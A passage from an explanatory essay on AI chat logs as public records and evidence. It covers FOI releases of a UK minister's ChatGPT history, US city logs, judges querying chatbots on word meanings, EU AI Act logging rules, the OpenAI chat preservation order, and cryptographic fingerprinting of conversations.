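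Freedom of information laws let people ask for the records that governments keep, so that they can find out how officials reached a decision. In January 2025 somebody asked Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the complete ChatGPT history of its minister, Peter Kyle. DSIT refused because the account mixed private and official chats, and separating them in the format requested would have cost more than the £600 limit, or 24 hours of work, above which a department may refuse a request (*Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025). The department suggested asking only for the official questions and replies as plain text, and released them a month later.

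The chats in DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) are harmless. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, and how to explain antimatter to someone without a scientific background. He also asked "What does digital inclusion mean?" and then "What's the definition of digital inclusion?" The two answers were much the same in substance, though the first included a list of five elements and the second was a single paragraph.

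The release gives no dates or model version, so it would make a poor citation. It also can't show whether any reply affected policy. In April, DSIT (2025) confirmed that it held similar chats by four other ministers but withheld them.

Requests to American cities produced far more. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) describes thousands of pages of logs from cities in Washington state, mainly Bellingham and Everett. Most were mundane, but some could be compared with the documents that came out of them. In one letter supporting a grant for the Lummi Nation, about half the sentences fully or partly matched ChatGPT's draft. Everett had told staff to label AI-generated material released for public policy decisions, but none of the records Sanford reviewed carried a label.

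The logs also preserved mistakes missing from the finished documents. ChatGPT invented passenger figures for Bellingham's airport and cited a state law that doesn't exist. When an Everett employee asked it to summarise 29 public comments on the city's growth, it reported "significant concerns" about rapid development. The employee thought the comments generally supported more housing and asked whether the analysis was right, and ChatGPT offered to redo it. Residents could learn only from the log that the first summary might have reversed their views.

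In a chat log, the user's questions can reveal more than the assistant's answers. Cascade PBS's *Bellingham city employee's AI use sparks investigation* reports that a city employee had asked ChatGPT to help "exclude" a company from a contract, and that the city opened an independent investigation.

Courts, regulators and the public can use chat logs only if they are saved. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, had used ChatGPT and Claude for her work, but the city released none of her chats. Lund said they weren't saved because she hadn't been logged in, which she now does. She considered the chats "transitory", a category of record that officials need not keep for long.

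In May 2026, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees the country's freedom of information law, published guidance for public bodies titled *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. Under the guidance, the law covers both the prompts and the replies when staff use AI for work. If the tool keeps past chats, the organisation must search it when someone requests them. It should also move official material into its own records system and decide how long to keep it. A body can't withhold a reply because it is wrong, but it should warn the requester of any doubts about accuracy.

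A complete chat log shows what an official read, but not why the official accepted it. The research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch tries to address this in guidelines from June 2026. In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Helming and Marsh worry less about false statements than about answers that frame the problem in a way the reader may not notice. In their example, a transport official asks for the best way to reduce traffic congestion, and the chatbot recommends charging drivers. When the official asks how to do it while limiting costs for poorer commuters, the chatbot recommends more public transport. Both answers are defensible, but the first depends on reading "best" as "most efficient".

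Their remedy applies wherever a chatbot might influence the goals, options or arguments behind a decision. One named person is responsible for how the team uses the chatbot, varies the questions, and consults experts or other sources. That person then writes a short record of how the chatbot affected the work, which of its suggestions the team adopted or doubted, and how the team explored other ways of seeing the problem.

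A second person checks the record before the document goes further. Officials under pressure could fill in such a form as mechanically as they accept a chatbot's answer, so the value of the check depends largely on whether the second person has the time and knowledge to object. The guidelines also warn that when several colleagues get the same recommendation from chatbots, they have not reached it independently.

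### Judges who ask chatbots what words mean

Judges often have to decide what an ordinary person would understand by a word in a contract or a law. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a US appeals court considered whether an insurance policy for "landscaping" covered a man who installed a trampoline at ground level. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether that was landscaping and got a yes from both. The court decided the case on other grounds, and Newsom described the experiment in a separate opinion.

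Some months later, in *United States v. Deleon*, the court had to decide whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun at him. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each for the phrase's ordinary meaning. The 30 replies differed in length and wording, but he found that they had a common core. The replies didn't decide this case either, because earlier rulings bound the court.

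Repeating the question was better than asking once, but ten replies per model is a small sample. A model with a 26% chance of giving a different meaning in each reply would still give its usual meaning ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). All 30 replies also answered the same wording, so they couldn't show how the models would have answered if Newsom had phrased the question differently.

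Researchers have since tested that. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), the law professor Jonathan Choi compared models' answers across many paraphrases of the same legal questions. He found that their judgments depended heavily on the phrasing, the choice of model, and how he turned the output into an answer. In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Purushothama, Min and colleagues changed the format of the question instead, and also found that models' judgments could swing widely. Those judgments matched ordinary people's only weakly to moderately, which is the more serious finding for Newsom's purpose because he wanted to learn how ordinary people understand language.

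Answers to hard legal questions can vary even without rewording. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme wrote 500 questions based on real cases, each with two parties and arguments for both sides. They repeated identical questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 at temperature zero, and each model sometimes gave different answers about who should win. They chose difficult disputes, so the results reveal little about how consistently a model would define a common word. All three studies also used models that companies have since replaced.

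A judge who still wants to ask a chatbot what a word means could choose several wordings of the question before seeing any replies, including some that favour each side, and publish every question and reply with the model version. The losing party could then check whether the answer depended on how the question was worded. If the replies differ, the word may be ambiguous, and a survey of people would be better evidence of what they understand by it.

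### What the EU AI Act requires companies to log

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for selecting job applicants, marking exams, assessing creditworthiness, and helping courts research and interpret the law. Makers must design these systems to record events automatically. The makers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws say otherwise.

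These duties, including logging, were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

An ordinary assistant will generally not be covered even then. The companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have other duties under the Act, such as documenting their models and telling users that they are dealing with an AI, but neither requires them to save conversations. If a firm uses one of these models to build a tool for ranking job applicants, that tool will have to keep logs. A tool sold to courts for interpreting statutes normally would too, so a European version of Newsom's experiment could fall under the rule if the court used a specialised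 product.

The Act also requires less than a complete audit trail. The logs must help people detect risks, trace major changes and monitor how the system works, but the Act lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. It gives regulators access to the logs but gives the public no general right to read them. A six-month retention period can also be short. If Air Canada had deleted Moffatt's chat after six months, it would have been gone nine months before the tribunal ruled.

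### The order to keep everyone's chats

A longer retention period also has drawbacks, as millions of ChatGPT users found in 2025. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and other publishers had brought similar claims. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and suspected that people who used it to get around a paywall would be especially likely to delete the chat afterwards.

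On 13 May 2025 Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased deleted and temporary chats within 30 days, but now it had to keep them for the free version of ChatGPT and for the Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions. The order also covered most developers' use of the API, but not the Enterprise and Edu products, or customers with a contract under which OpenAI stores nothing.

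OpenAI objected that the order overrode its promises to users, but a more senior judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. In the autumn the two sides agreed to end it, and the duty to save new chats stopped on 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved, along with new ones from certain accounts the publishers had identified, so a conversation about an illness that a user deleted in July 2025 might still exist.

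The parties then disputed which chats the publishers could read. The publishers had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later argued that even this was too much, since more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. Wang still ordered it to hand over the whole sample with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. A random sample makes sense for measuring how often something happens, because a search for copied articles alone would not show how rare they were. But removing names and account numbers doesn't fully protect people who describe their job, town and family in their chats.

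Users generally can't rely on legal privilege either. American law protects confidential communications with a lawyer and "work product", which is material prepared for a lawsuit. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a man facing fraud charges had used Claude to work on his defence without his lawyers asking him to. The court held that neither protection applied. Alston & Bird note that one reason for the work product ruling was that Anthropic's terms allowed it to disclose chats to the authorities. In the same month, a Michigan court refused to order a plaintiff who had no lawyer to hand over ChatGPT conversations about the case. It regarded ChatGPT as a tool for preparing the case, not another person to whom the plaintiff had disclosed anything.

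The two rulings differ partly because one man had lawyers and acted without them, while the plaintiff in the other case was doing a lawyer's work. They also differ on whether typing into a chatbot is like writing in a notebook, which keeps the material confidential, or like telling a stranger who may talk to the police, which gives up confidentiality with the first message. Privilege was never properly at issue in Krafton's case, because Kim had already shared the replies with colleagues.

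In Europe, people can ask a company to erase their personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). One exception covers data needed for legal claims, so people can't use this right to destroy evidence once a claim is under way. But the exception doesn't let companies keep everyone's chats forever just because someone might sue.

### Proving a text without storing it

Moffatt needed a record that Air Canada couldn't deny, while the users in the OpenAI case needed the company not to have one. A company could meet both needs by signing each reply with a secret key and leaving the user with the only readable copy. Anyone could check the signature, but nobody else could forge it. If Moffatt had saved a signed chat, Air Canada could have deleted its own copy and still been unable to claim that his was fake.

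A company can also keep a fingerprint, which is a checksum of the conversation mixed with a long random number:

*F* = hash(random number + conversation)

1. When the chat ends, the server calculates *F* and stores it with the date.
2. It gives the user the text and the random number, and deletes both from its own systems.
3. If a dispute arises, the user shows the text and the random number to the court.
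4. The court recalculates *F*. If it matches the stored fingerprint, nobody has changed a word.

Without the random number, anyone who obtained the fingerprints could calculate the checksums of "Who is the Pope?" paired with a few likely replies and find out who had asked. The fingerprint should also cover the whole conversation, so that nobody can hide a leading question by submitting only the reply.

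Each arrangement helps different people:

| What happens to the chat | Moffatt wants to prove a reply | Krafton's opponents want Kim's chats | Publishers want millions of strangers' chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company keeps everything | Possible, if the company cooperates or a court orders it | Possible | Possible |
| The company deletes it after 30 days | Only with a saved copy or a quick request | Only if they act within 30 days | Recent chats only |
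| The user holds a signed copy and the company deletes its own | Possible | Only if Kim kept his copy | Not from the company |
| The user holds the text and the company keeps a fingerprint | Possible | Only if Kim kept the text, but they could show that a chat is missing | Not from the company |

Short retention is the simplest method to introduce, but a court can suspend it, as Wang did. A judge could also order a company to stop deleting the text behind its fingerprints, though that would affect only later chats. All these methods require the company to read the conversation while the model answers, so users still have to trust the company to delete the text afterwards. Many people would also lose their copies.

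This approach is weakest when a user wants the record to disappear. A stored fingerprint would at least have shown that Kim had a conversation on 2 June, and judges can hold a missing document against the person who should have produced it. Rivers did something similar when Air Canada failed to provide evidence of its bereavement fares. But a list of when everyone used a chatbot is personal information, so companies would have to protect it and eventually delete it.

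That is not enough for officials, because the person whose conduct is in question should not hold the only copy of the chats. The ICO's approach suits them better because it puts work chats into the organisation's records, where somebody else decides how long to keep them. Ministers can use a separate account for private questions. If Kyle had done so, DSIT would not have had to sort his private chats from his official ones.
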